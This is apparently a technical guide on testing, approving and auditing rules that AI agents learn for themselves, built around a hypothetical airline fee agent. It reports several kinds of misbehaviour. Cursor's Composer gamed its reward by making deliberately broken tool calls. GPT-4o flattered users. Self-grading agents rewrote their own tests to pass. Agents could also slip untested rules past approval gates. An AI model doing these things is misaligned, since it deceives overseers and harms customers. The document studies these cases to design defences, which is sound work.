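| Rules added since the reference | Newly fail | Newly pass | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 26 | 6 | 0.0005 |

The airline should therefore limit the total loss since the reference version as well as the loss from each rule. GRASP's regression budget doesn't limit the total.

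Comparing new versions only with the agent without learned rules, the baseline for the safety cases, isn't enough here. An agent can lose everything it has learned and still match that baseline, as split 101 suggests. The airline should also keep the best version so far and compare new versions with it. That version's top score may be partly luck, so the airline should rerun it on fresh cases before making it the standard.

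If the total loss exceeds the limit, the airline has to find the rules responsible. Removing rules one at a time would change the result by about one point, which is too small to detect with 200 cases. Removing ten at a time would change it by about ten points, enough to identify the harmful groups. The airline could then return those groups to candidate status and retest their rules on a larger set.

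## Can live feedback replace tests before activation?

Testing one rule carefully takes hundreds of agent runs, while the airline's customers already rate the agent's work every day. A team could skip the test suite and use those ratings to decide which rules to keep. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, does something similar with Bugbot, its code-review product. Bugbot reads pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments on likely bugs.

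### How Bugbot's learned rules become active

In July 2025, developers fixed 52% of Bugbot's reported bugs before merging the code. By April 2026, when Zhao announced learned rules, the share was 78%. Zhao credits the improvement to offline experiments, in which Cursor changed Bugbot, tested whether this share rose, and released the change only if it did.

Bugbot derives candidate rules from votes on its comments, developers' replies, and human reviewers' comments about problems it missed. It keeps checking these candidates against new pull requests. A candidate can become active as favourable signals accumulate, and Bugbot can disable an active rule if the signals turn negative. Learning is enabled in more than 110,000 repositories and has produced more than 44,000 rules. Since each rule belongs to one repository, at least about 60% of those repositories have no learned rule yet.

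Replacing tests with live feedback suits code review fairly well. Teams disagree about which comments are useful, so no shared test suite could score every team's rules. Users are also hard to imitate in a test. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.), an article about Cursor's coding model, points out that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. And a bad rule often does little harm, because a developer who knows the code can ignore a useless comment.

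Cursor doesn't report how many signals a candidate needs, how it judges a rule that isn't yet influencing reviews, or whether it runs each rule through an offline test suite. It also gives no figure for the effect of the rules alone. GitHub (2026) measured the effect of memory in its own coding assistant, Copilot, by giving memory to only some users. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests with memory and 83% without it. For code review, 77% of feedback was positive with memory and 75% without it. These averages cover the memory system as a whole, not individual entries.

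According to Cursor's product documentation, *Bugbot*, a team can see how many findings involved each rule and what share of them it accepted. These figures would expose a rule that makes Bugbot complain needlessly, but not one that makes it miss bugs. If developers keep voting down comments about permission checks, Bugbot might learn to stop making them, and developers would then have no comment to vote down when it missed a permission bug.

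A developer can also write "@cursor remember" and a fact in a pull request. Bugbot then saves the fact as a learned rule and applies it to future reviews. The description of this feature has no mention of a candidate stage. In the forum post *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, one customer asked Cursor for a mode in which a person must approve each rule before Bugbot applies it.

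Cursor is stricter with its coding model, Composer, which it trains on users' reactions. It can release a new version every five hours, but each version must first pass evaluation suites. Jackson and colleagues describe two flaws in the training signal. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor discovered the second problem through monitoring, after the model had started editing less.

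### Five stars for the wrong answer

The airline would get much less feedback than Cursor does. Suppose its agent handles 1,000 conversations a day, 2% of them mention an emergency, and 5% of customers leave a rating. The airline then gets one rating a day from conversations that mention an emergency. If one in ten of those conversations ends in an undeserved waiver, it gets a rating from such a customer about every ten days. That customer gives five stars, while the customer whose neighbour is in hospital, and who is correctly charged the fee, gives one. A system that promotes rules on praise and disables them on complaints would tend to keep the broad emergency rule and drop the narrow one.

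Collecting more ratings doesn't correct a bias that all the ratings share. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, simulated 3,000 series of ten proposed changes, about half of them harmful. A harmful change lowered the true score by 0.10, but the evaluator scored every change 0.25 too high, so the harm looked like a gain of 0.15. A gate that relied on the evaluator's scores accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of the 3,000 series. The result was the same with 5,000 cases per change as with 80,000. About three series would contain no harmful changes by chance, so the gate probably accepted at least one harmful change in every series that contained any.

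Lonkar's alternative gate compares the evaluator's scores with a trusted measure on separate cases and subtracts any excess. It accepted no harmful changes, though with 5,000 cases of each kind it accepted only 66% of the good ones. The simulation used invented scores rather than a real agent, but the remedy is practical. The airline could have staff check a random sample of conversations against the policy to see how far it can trust the ratings.

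### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it much more sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update changed the model's weights through training, so it isn't direct evidence about learned rules. But OpenAI had approved it partly on the kind of evidence that Bugbot uses for its rules.

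OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what each check had found:

| Check before release | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good | None of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Votes, preferences and usage patterns didn't measure sycophancy in enough detail |
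| Expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | They were more worried about tone, and the company gave their doubts too little weight |

OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

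OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it could see that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Through monitoring, OpenAI found in about three days a problem that every earlier check had missed, but only after the update had reached a product with 500 million weekly users, according to its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

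Offline tests and the live trial both failed in this episode, so it doesn't show that offline tests are better. A larger user trial might not have helped, because the users liked the problem behaviour. A test for sycophancy would have had a better chance of catching it, and OpenAI added such tests to its release process. It also decided that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release even when user trials look good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned an optional early trial for some releases.

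In October 2025, OpenAI added sets of test cases on emotional reliance and mental health. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it still had the highest sycophancy score of the company's models.

OpenAI now also uses past conversations to preview a release, a method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Researchers remove the model's last reply from recent conversations and have the unreleased model write a new one. They look for new kinds of misbehaviour, estimate how common each kind will be, and compare the estimates with real use after the release. They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before seeing any usage data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how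 often AI models will fail*. The method supplements OpenAI's other safety tests rather than replacing them. Even with all these tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that seeing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

### Running a rule silently

The airline can get evidence from real customers without letting an untested rule affect them. In a silent trial, also called a shadow deployment, the live agent answers the customer while a copy with the candidate rule reads the same messages. The system records what the copy would have done, but the copy can't send messages or change bookings.

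With 20 emergencies a day, a two-week trial would cover about 280. Staff could start with the conversations where the two versions charge different fees. They would soon find the board meetings and broken-down cars, described in customers' own words. They would also learn how often the rule applies and roughly what it would cost, which a test suite can't show because someone chose its cases.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared silent trials with ordinary isolated tests on a simulated robot that grasps and places objects. The isolated tests found 60% of the problems caught before activation, and the silent trials found the other 40%, including every case of unstable retrying. The researchers also simulated the live conditions and planted many of the faults, so the 40% figure may not hold for an airline.

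Like a replay, a silent trial becomes less informative once the copy asks a question that the live agent didn't, because the customer never answers it. The copy also needs read-only access to current bookings, and running it on every conversation roughly doubles the model costs. The airline could save money by running it only when a customer mentions an emergency, but it would miss any effect on customers who just want to add a bag.

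Bugbot has part of what a silent trial needs. A team can request a "dry run", which reviews a pull request and stores the findings without posting them. But the request takes only the pull request's address and the dry-run setting, so a team can't use it to add a candidate rule to that run alone.

### Releasing it to a few customers

The next step is to let the rule affect a small share of customers, which software teams call a canary release. The bank Nubank does this with its customer-service agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Each version started with 1% of traffic, but only after the team had used offline tests to reject unpromising candidates.

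The versions with fewer failures in the offline tests also tended to get better ratings from customers. The comparison covers few versions, and the team chose which ones customers saw, so it can't show that the tests always predict the ratings. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless value offline testing because live signals are "slow, sparse". They also warn that a team can raise its agent's ratings by passing difficult customers to human staff. Nubank therefore also tracks how many problems the agent solves without human help.

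*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends showing a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. At the airline, 10% of traffic for two days would include only about four emergencies. If the broad rule gives an undeserved waiver in a quarter of emergencies, there is a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that the trial would include no undeserved waivers. With 1% of traffic, or ten conversations a day, a rarer fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 would appear about once every 100 days.

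The airline should therefore choose the share from the conversations the rule is likely to affect. If it applies the rule to a random half of the emergencies, it gets ten relevant conversations a day. Staff can check all ten against the policy, which matters because the booking database shows that the agent waived a fee but not whether anyone was in hospital. Applying the rule to a smaller random share of the other conversations would help reveal side effects.

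| Stage | Who a mistake affects | What it can reveal about the broad fee rule | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Nobody | Waivers for known boundary cases, such as the board meeting | Situations that no tester imagined |
| Silent trial | Nobody, if the copy can't act | Real requests that trigger the rule by mistake, and their likely cost | How customers respond to the agent's new behaviour |
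| Small release | A few customers and the airline | Changes in customers' behaviour, such as new claims of an emergency | Rare faults, and mistakes that customers like |
| Full release with monitoring | Everyone | Slow changes and rare faults | Harm that nobody measures |

### Deciding when to stop

Lonkar recommends fixing the stopping conditions before the trial and naming someone with the authority to stop it. The airline might stop the trial as soon as the agent reveals another passenger's itinerary, or after three undeserved waivers. At ten emergencies a day, a rule that wrongly waives the fee in a quarter of them would probably reach three on the second day, at a cost of $450. Simple limits like these should hold even if customer satisfaction rises, and they avoid the errors that come from repeating an ordinary significance test every morning.

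The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also suggests automatic triggers, such as a privacy alert or an unusual mix of tool calls. If the agent normally looks up one booking per customer and starts looking up six, the airline can pause the rule before anyone complains.

The rule must also stay the same during the trial. If the agent rewrites it halfway through, the airline can't tell which version produced the results. Lonkar treats each new version as a new candidate. Any further rules the agent writes from the trial conversations should also remain candidates, because deleting the original rule won't remove them.

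Rollback needs to be tested before the trial begins. In the robot study, the system restored the earlier version in only 79.6% of attempts when the researchers disturbed its sensors, movements or surroundings. Removing one sentence from an agent's context should be easier than restoring a robot's controls, but rollback can't undo what the agent has already done. The airline could ask customers to repay the fees, though it would probably prefer to absorb the loss. If the agent has disclosed an itinerary to a stranger, the airline can't reverse that. Lonkar therefore suggests silent running or human approval, rather than a live trial, for agents that can change records or trigger outside actions. For the fee rule, a person could confirm each waiver during the trial.

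Anthropic promised both broader tests and gradual rollouts for some prompt changes, which fits this order. For the airline, a small live release makes sense after the rule has passed its boundary and safety cases. A rule about the tone of greetings could go straight to a small release, because its mistakes do little harm and customers can judge the result themselves.

### Why approval expires

A rule passes its tests with a particular model, set of tools and policy, and any of these can change later. When Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up the customer's details before answering. Its instructions didn't explicitly require the lookup, and GPT-5 followed them more literally than GPT-4.1 had. The team added one instruction to use the tools first, and the new version then made fewer mistakes in every tested category except conciseness.

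The airline's fee rule could fail in the same way if the old model checks who owns the booking before waiving the fee and the new one does only what the rule mentions. GRASP's libraries helped with some models and tools and hurt with others. Gupta and colleagues run their full evaluation suite before any model change and keep separate baseline results for each model.

A new tool or policy can have the same effect. Suppose an updated booking tool automatically waives the fee for bereaved customers. An agent that still follows the old rule might refund $150 that the customer never paid. If the airline starts requiring a hospital letter, the agent will keep granting waivers without one.

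A provider can update a hosted model without changing its name, so the team using it may not know that anything has changed. For such updates, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose in *Test Before You Deploy* that each company write down what the model must do, group its tests by risk, and set a pass mark for each group. A coding assistant might need to pass 95% of its database tests, produce valid data formats every time and have no security violations. If the model misses any of these marks, the company reviews the update before adopting it.

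Chishti and colleagues tried 25 prompts on seven Claude models by hand, running each prompt three to five times. Code for logins and database queries stayed fairly stable across versions, while outputs for tasks requiring structured data changed more. An overall average could hide that difference. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 on one day and failed a test the next. The researchers suggest the provider made an unannounced change, but with so few runs it could be ordinary variation. They used Claude's web interface, which doesn't show the exact model version, and chose their pass marks by intuition.

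Their gate works best when a company can choose whether to adopt a new model. If the provider has already changed the model behind the same name, the gate can only raise an alarm. The airline could run a small fixed set of cases every night and start the full suite if the results fall outside their usual range. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* also recommends recording the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy with each run. If the airline attaches the same details to each rule's approval, it can tell which approvals are out of date.

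The airline shouldn't suspend every learned rule whenever the model changes, because that would also remove the rule against reading card numbers aloud. Before a planned change, it can run the new model with and without the rule library, which takes about as much testing as a single rule. It would need to test rules separately only if the library broke some cases or the new model seemed to do as well without it.

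### When to retire a rule

GitHub automatically deletes any fact or preference in Copilot's memory that goes unused for 28 days, though successful use may restart that period. Facts about a repository also link to the code that supports them, and Copilot checks that the code still supports a fact before using it. GitHub reports that its agents consistently noticed the contradictions in tests with planted false memories.

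The airline could link each rule to the paragraph of policy behind it and suspend the rule when that paragraph changes. The 28-day limit would be a bad idea for some rules, because an instruction for volcanic ash closures may go unused for years and still be correct at the next eruption. Frequent use doesn't prove that a rule is good either, as the emergency rule shows.

A hint that a fact has changed is also poor grounds for retiring it. Even the more careful prompt that Chen and Le tested retired 15.5% of the stored facts that had only a hint of change, and the true error rate may be higher. It retired 12 of the 25 such facts labelled by people, compared with 3 of the 72 labelled by language models. People labelled mostly the harder cases, so the gap doesn't show which labels were better.

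Chen and Le propose keeping the old entry and attaching the hint as evidence to check, although they haven't tested this in a working memory system. If an internal memo mentions that the airline is reviewing its change fees, the fee rule should stay active with the memo attached, and someone should ask the policy team. Once the airline publishes a new policy with a start date, the old rule can expire on that date.

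## How can a system ensure that no rule bypasses the gate?

An agent that can write to its own rule library can skip the test suite, so an airline with a good suite can still expose customers to untested rules. Instructing the agent to test each rule first won't prevent this, since the model may not follow that instruction, just as it may not follow any other text in its context. Ordinary code has to control which rules take effect, and the agent must not have permission to change that code.

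### From candidate to active rule

A system can enforce the gate in five steps:

1. The agent saves its rule in a candidate store. Its login can add entries there and can't write to any other part of the rule system.
2. A separate test service computes a digest of the candidate, a short code that changes if even one character does. It then runs the agent with and without the candidate on the test suite.
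3. If the results meet the limits, an approver signs a record of exactly what the service tested.
4. The runtime, the program that assembles the agent's context, loads a rule only if its digest matches a valid approval.
5. If a result or signature is missing, the rule stays a candidate.

*Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service, Zep Agent Skills, that has much of this design. An agent's search never returns a candidate, and an edit creates a new version instead of overwriting the old one. If a customer requires certain evaluations, a candidate stays inactive until it passes them all. If the customer requires human approval, a program can't use its access key to approve a candidate.

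By default, though, Zep activates any candidate that passes its own checks, without a person's approval or a trial run. An airline would have to turn on both. The published experiments used automatic approval, so they don't measure how much the stricter settings help.

The simulated robot study *Governed Capability Evolution* compared staged activation with immediate replacement over six rounds of upgrades. With immediate replacement, the robot succeeded at 72.9% of tasks, but 60% of activations were unsafe by the last round. With staged activation, it succeeded at 67.4% of tasks and no activation was unsafe. The study used upgrades with planted faults, so the difference may be smaller for real upgrades.

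The fifth step is easy to get wrong. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check lets a change through if its status is successful, skipped or neutral. If the airline's test copy of its booking system crashes overnight and the suite skips every fee case, the gate should treat the fee rule as untested.

A fault in the approval service shouldn't empty the library either, so the runtime should keep using the last approved version.

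### What the approval covers

For the airline's narrower fee rule, the signed record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule text | Digest b71c |
| Source | Transcript of the intensive-care conversation |
| Rule library | Version 12 before the change, version 13 after it |
| Agent | Exact versions of the model, prompt and tools in the test |
| Test suite | Version 31, with the result of every run |
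| Approver | Fee policy manager, 3 March |
| End of approval | 3 September, or any earlier change to the fee policy |

Editing a rule after approval changes its digest, so the approval no longer applies. The digests below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Event | Digest | Approval | Library the agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes "waive the change fee when the customer reports an emergency" | 3f9a | None | Version 12 |
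| The board-meeting case fails, and staff narrow the rule to a close relative's death or hospital stay | b71c | None | Version 12 |
| The narrow rule passes, and the manager signs | b71c | Valid | Version 13 |
| A colleague adds "or another serious emergency" | e402 | None | Version 13, with the text the manager signed |
| The edited rule fails the car-breakdown case | e402 | Refused | Version 13 |

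An attacker could use the same opening. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that someone could wait for an approval and then add dangerous code just before the change goes live.

Checking that the new text is similar to the approved text isn't enough. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) measures how many words two versions of an agent's instructions share. Adding one new word to a text with 100 distinct words gives a similarity of 0.99, and the system treats 0.80 or higher as low risk. Deleting "close" from "close relative" would therefore pass, though it could extend the waiver to distant cousins.

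If each rule's approval is tied to a library version, promoting any rule changes the library and would void every other rule's approval. The approver should therefore sign the complete new library, and the runtime should load it as a unit.

This also catches conflicts between rules that the airline tests at the same time. Suppose "booking first" and "end when the booking appears" each pass with version 13. The airline promotes "booking first", which creates version 14. The result for "end when the booking appears" is now out of date, and a new test with version 14 would show that nobody pays the fee. GitHub can similarly dismiss an approval if the underlying code has changed since the review.

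The agent should keep the same library version throughout a conversation. Otherwise it might promise a waiver under version 13 and charge the fee under version 14. *Knowing When Not to Reuse* (2026) describes such a system for agents that train other models. The system keeps the library fixed during each run, then checks the new entries' sources and looks for conflicts before creating a new version.

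The signature needs protection too. By default, Madatha's system stamps its list of installed files with a key stored on the same machine. Madatha acknowledges that a program running under the same user account could read the key and forge a stamp, so the stamp mainly detects accidental changes. Google Cloud's Binary Authorization, which controls software deployments, uses pairs of keys instead. Each check signs its result with a private key, and the deployment system verifies the signature with the matching public key. If the airline does the same, the agent's machine needs only the public key, which can't create a signature.

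A valid signature shows that the runtime has loaded the approved text. As *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out, it doesn't show that the text produces good behaviour, so tests are still needed to check that.

### When rules live in two places

A gate on one rule store does little if the agent also reads rules from an ungated one. The forum post *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, in which a Cursor customer asked for an approval mode, describes this problem. The customer's team kept its written rules in its code repository, where colleagues reviewed every change. Bugbot's learned rules were stored only in Cursor's dashboard, without version history, and could duplicate or contradict the written ones.

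The customer wanted each learned rule to become a pull request. An agent would compare the rule with the existing ones, a person would approve it, and the dashboard copy would then switch off. However, Bugbot's comments gave a learned rule's ID, title and dashboard link, but not necessarily its full text or whether it was active.

Another user suggested a script that copies the learned rules into the repository whenever someone uploads code. This would give the team a history of the rules but wouldn't gate them, because Bugbot would already be following them when the script ran. The customer preferred to copy them into a file of candidate rules first. Even then, the team would need a way to keep the dashboard rules inactive until someone approved them.

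Written rules often get little oversight as well. Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files from a study of 10,008 public GitHub repositories. After adjusting for copied repositories, 10.1% were exact duplicates of files elsewhere, and 58% had only one saved version, though some of these may have been new. Public repositories also include many hobby projects, so companies may oversee their rules more closely.

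The airline should list every source that can put text into the agent's context, including old transcripts, customer preferences and tool descriptions. The runtime should load text only from those sources. If the agent can run shell commands, its user account must also lack permission to edit the approved files, the runtime or the list.

A learned rule shouldn't expand what the agent is allowed to do either. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends that a modified agent never gain broader access than the version it came from. If the agent can waive fees only up to $150 and a learned rule tells it to waive $500, the booking system should reject the waiver.

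### Who may change the tests?

Song bans a system from altering the criteria used to judge its own changes. File permissions need to enforce this ban, because agents have altered evaluation settings in practice.

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model grades its own work. Seven models wrote programs to play five Atari games, and over ten rounds they could rewrite both the programs and the tests. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but in 15 of them it played worse than choosing moves at random.

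Guo and colleagues then added a hidden test called SEAL. It compares each new program with the current one and rejects the new one if it is clearly worse. The model receives only the gate's decision to accept or reject its change. In the game Breakout, all six models tested finished with higher scores with SEAL than with no gate. Showing the models the hidden scores lowered the results for five of them and made no difference for the sixth. Each result comes from only three runs, and some varied widely.

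The hidden test may be less important than these results suggest. In a smaller comparison, four models had the same number of attempts at Breakout under each method. The average final score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate based on the model's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the gain came from a gate that could keep the old version, even when the model had written the tests. The airline can therefore let its agent suggest test cases, as long as those aren't the only ones.

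The rule writer also shouldn't see the held-out cases, or it could write exceptions that fit only those. In *EvoSkill v2* (2026), the component that writes skills runs on a separate machine, which receives only training attempts and their scores. The system fixes the split between training and test tasks before any skill is written. Otherwise the component could raise its score by dropping the tasks it fails, and the run would look like a normal success.

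Writing a rule doesn't require any tools. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a design in which the component that drafts changes receives a diagnosis of the failures and returns a proposed edit. It can't run tests or apply the edit.

Anthropic's sample setup for automated checks lets a pull request change the tests used to grade it. Before each run, the setup deletes the tests from the agent's working folder so the agent doesn't come across them there, then grades the result with a separate copy. But the script makes that copy from the proposed version of the project. If one pull request broadens the fee rule and changes the board-meeting case to expect a waiver, the script will grade the rule with the altered case. A reviewer might notice, but it would be safer to take the tests from the approved main version and require their owner to approve any changes.

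At the airline, a quality team could own the tests and pass marks, and the team that wants a rule could request changes to them. A new pass mark should apply only to later candidates, so that nobody can lower the mark to approve a rule that has just failed.

Even with separate roles, someone must still run the agent with the new rule. Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (*Admitted Is Not Effective*, 2026) built a coding system in which one agent reviews code, another proposes rules based on the review comments, and a third accepts or rejects the rules. The proposing agent can't see the reviewer's instructions, and a program rejects any rule that shares six consecutive words with them.

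The system accepted 55 of 89 proposals and rejected eight because they cited comments that didn't exist. But on held-out tasks, it solved 62 of 240 before learning and 56 afterwards, a difference that chance could explain. The judging agent had checked the evidence for each rule but hadn't tested the rule's effect. The system never deleted a rule in 40 rounds of proposals, partly because it kept no record of whether each rule had worked.

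### Agent Gym: an expert approves each rule

*Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, August 2026), a framework from Google Cloud, lets experts in the business control which rules become active. Each rule has a set of conditions and a correction. A separate program applies the correction to the agent's finished output, and the rule doesn't enter the agent's context. The published example processes invoices.

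An expert describes a mistake in plain language, and a model drafts a rule. Ordinary code then makes three checks:

1. The rule has the required format, or schema.
2. Its conditions match the case the expert is reviewing. If they don't, the model broadens them.
3. Its conditions don't match other cases unintentionally in a sample of past work. If they do, the model adds a condition, such as a vendor's name or a range of amounts.

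The cycle runs up to three times. If unintended matches remain, the expert sees a warning but can still approve the rule. No rule takes effect without an expert's approval. The system saves a timestamped backup before every change, and each rule has an "enabled" flag that lets staff switch the rule off without deleting its history.

For the airline, the first draft of the rule might set the fee to zero whenever a message contains "emergency". The third check would find the board meeting case if the sample included it. It would also find other bereaved customers, who should get the waiver. If the model treated those customers as unintended matches too, it might narrow the rule to the first customer's route.

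These checks show when a rule applies, but not whether its correction is right. A rule that set the fee to $15 instead of $0 could pass all three, and only the expert could then catch the error. Omran and colleagues' claim that the process "guarantees rule correctness" is therefore too strong.

Omran and colleagues evaluate Agent Gym with one working implementation and a set of software tests for its parts. They don't measure whether the rules reduce mistakes, and the system doesn't yet track how well each rule performs. Agent Gym is a useful design for approval and recovery, but there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

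### Matching the checks to the risk

Most rules don't need every check. The airline could use tiers like these, with pnpm as an example from its software team:

| Rule | Tests before activation | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| One user's formatting preference, such as short replies | Confirm that it loads only for that user and changes no tool calls | None |
| One project's working habit, such as using pnpm | Build the project once | Project owner |
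| Shared rule about wording, such as a warmer greeting | A sample of ordinary and safety cases, then a small release | Automatic if it passes |
| Shared rule about ordinary work, such as checking for seats before asking for a new date | All cases for that task, boundary cases and safety cases | The person responsible for that task |
| Shared rule about payments, permissions or personal data | Full suite with repeated runs, new boundary cases, all safety cases and a silent trial | Two people, including one from outside the team that wants the rule |

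A rule's wording can hide its risk. For example, "Skip unnecessary questions" sounds like a style rule, but it could stop the agent from confirming a payment. The test service should compare the agent's tool calls with and without the candidate rule, and move the rule to the top tier if calls involving payments or permissions change. Chalef and colleagues also use tools to identify risk. A Zep customer can require human approval for any skill that uses certain tools.

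A rule that moves from one user to everyone needs a new test at the higher tier. In Zep, a skill shared with another agent's library becomes a candidate there, even if it was active in the original library.

For the top tier, *FINSKILLOPS* (2026) offers a strict standard. Its system, which answers questions about company filings, accepts a new skill only if the skill breaks no case in a protected suite and never activates on a set of questions outside its scope. The airline would need to run each case several times to apply this standard fairly.

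Approval doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow a rule. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues planted rules that were easy to check. The agent added the one required comment to 65% of changed files, but added the required label to only 16% of changed functions. If the airline must never waive more than $150, the booking system should enforce that limit itself.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

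Medical-device regulation offers a precedent for approving types of change in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices submit a predetermined change control plan when they first apply to sell a device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they may have. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) that this may be especially useful for devices that evolve over time.

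The airline could write a similar plan for its fee rules. The plan might allow learned rules that clarify who qualifies for a waiver under the current policy. It would specify the boundary cases, the number of runs, the largest acceptable loss and the people who can approve a rule. A rule that creates a new kind of waiver would fall outside the plan and need a management decision first. Unlike the manufacturer, the airline would approve its own plan, so it should at least involve someone who doesn't benefit from faster releases.

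Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning after release doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one. The high-risk obligations take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

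### Emergency changes and expiry

A rule that stops the agent from reading card numbers aloud can't wait for the full suite and two approvers. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes a "breakglass" option in Binary Authorization for emergencies. It lets someone deploy software that violates the normal policy by explicitly marking the deployment as an exception.

The airline could let an on-call manager activate an urgent rule after a dozen quick tests. The manager would need a separate login that the agent can't use, and the system would record the reason. The full suite would run that night, and the rule would need normal approval within 48 hours.

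This route should be open only to rules that restrict the agent. If a volcanic eruption strands thousands of passengers, staff can grant waivers themselves until the new waiver rule passes its tests. The manager should also be able to switch off any rule immediately, except a restriction, which needs a privacy and safety test first.

What happens when an approval expires should also depend on what the rule does. When the fee rule's approval expires, the runtime should stop loading it, and the agent should pass affected customers to staff. When the card-number rule's approval expires, the runtime should keep loading it and alert the rule's owner, because removing the rule would bring back the leak. This is an exception to the requirement for a valid approval, so the airline should list in advance the rules it covers. The agent shouldn't be able to add its own rules to that list.

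During a planned model change, the old model should keep running with its approved library until the new combination passes.

### Keeping a record the agent can't edit

The record of each conversation needs to include the library version the agent used. If a customer complains in June about a fee from April, staff can then find that version, the rule that applied and the tests used to approve it. They can also look for other customers who were treated the same way.

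*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends recording each change, who requested and authorised it, how long it lasts and how to reverse it. The agent shouldn't write this record, because an agent that could turn off an approval could also leave that change out of the record. The event log in Nakajima's Regimes goes further by preserving enough detail to replay each decision.

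Each entry in Madatha's audit log includes a digest of its own contents, which exposes a careless edit. As the paper describes the check, however, someone could delete a whole entry, or change one and recompute its digest, without being detected. Including the previous entry's digest in each new one would expose a missing entry in the middle of the log. Someone who could rewrite the whole log could still recompute every digest, so the airline should store a copy where neither the agent nor the rule writer can change it.

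Little of the research on agent memory deals with these controls. *Always-On Agents* found that 88 of 435 works dealt with audit and 27 with rollback.

The log should include rejected candidates as well as approved ones, because an agent that keeps submitting slightly different versions of a useless rule may eventually get one through by chance. The test service can then use the log to detect repeated attempts and require new test cases or stronger evidence before accepting another version.
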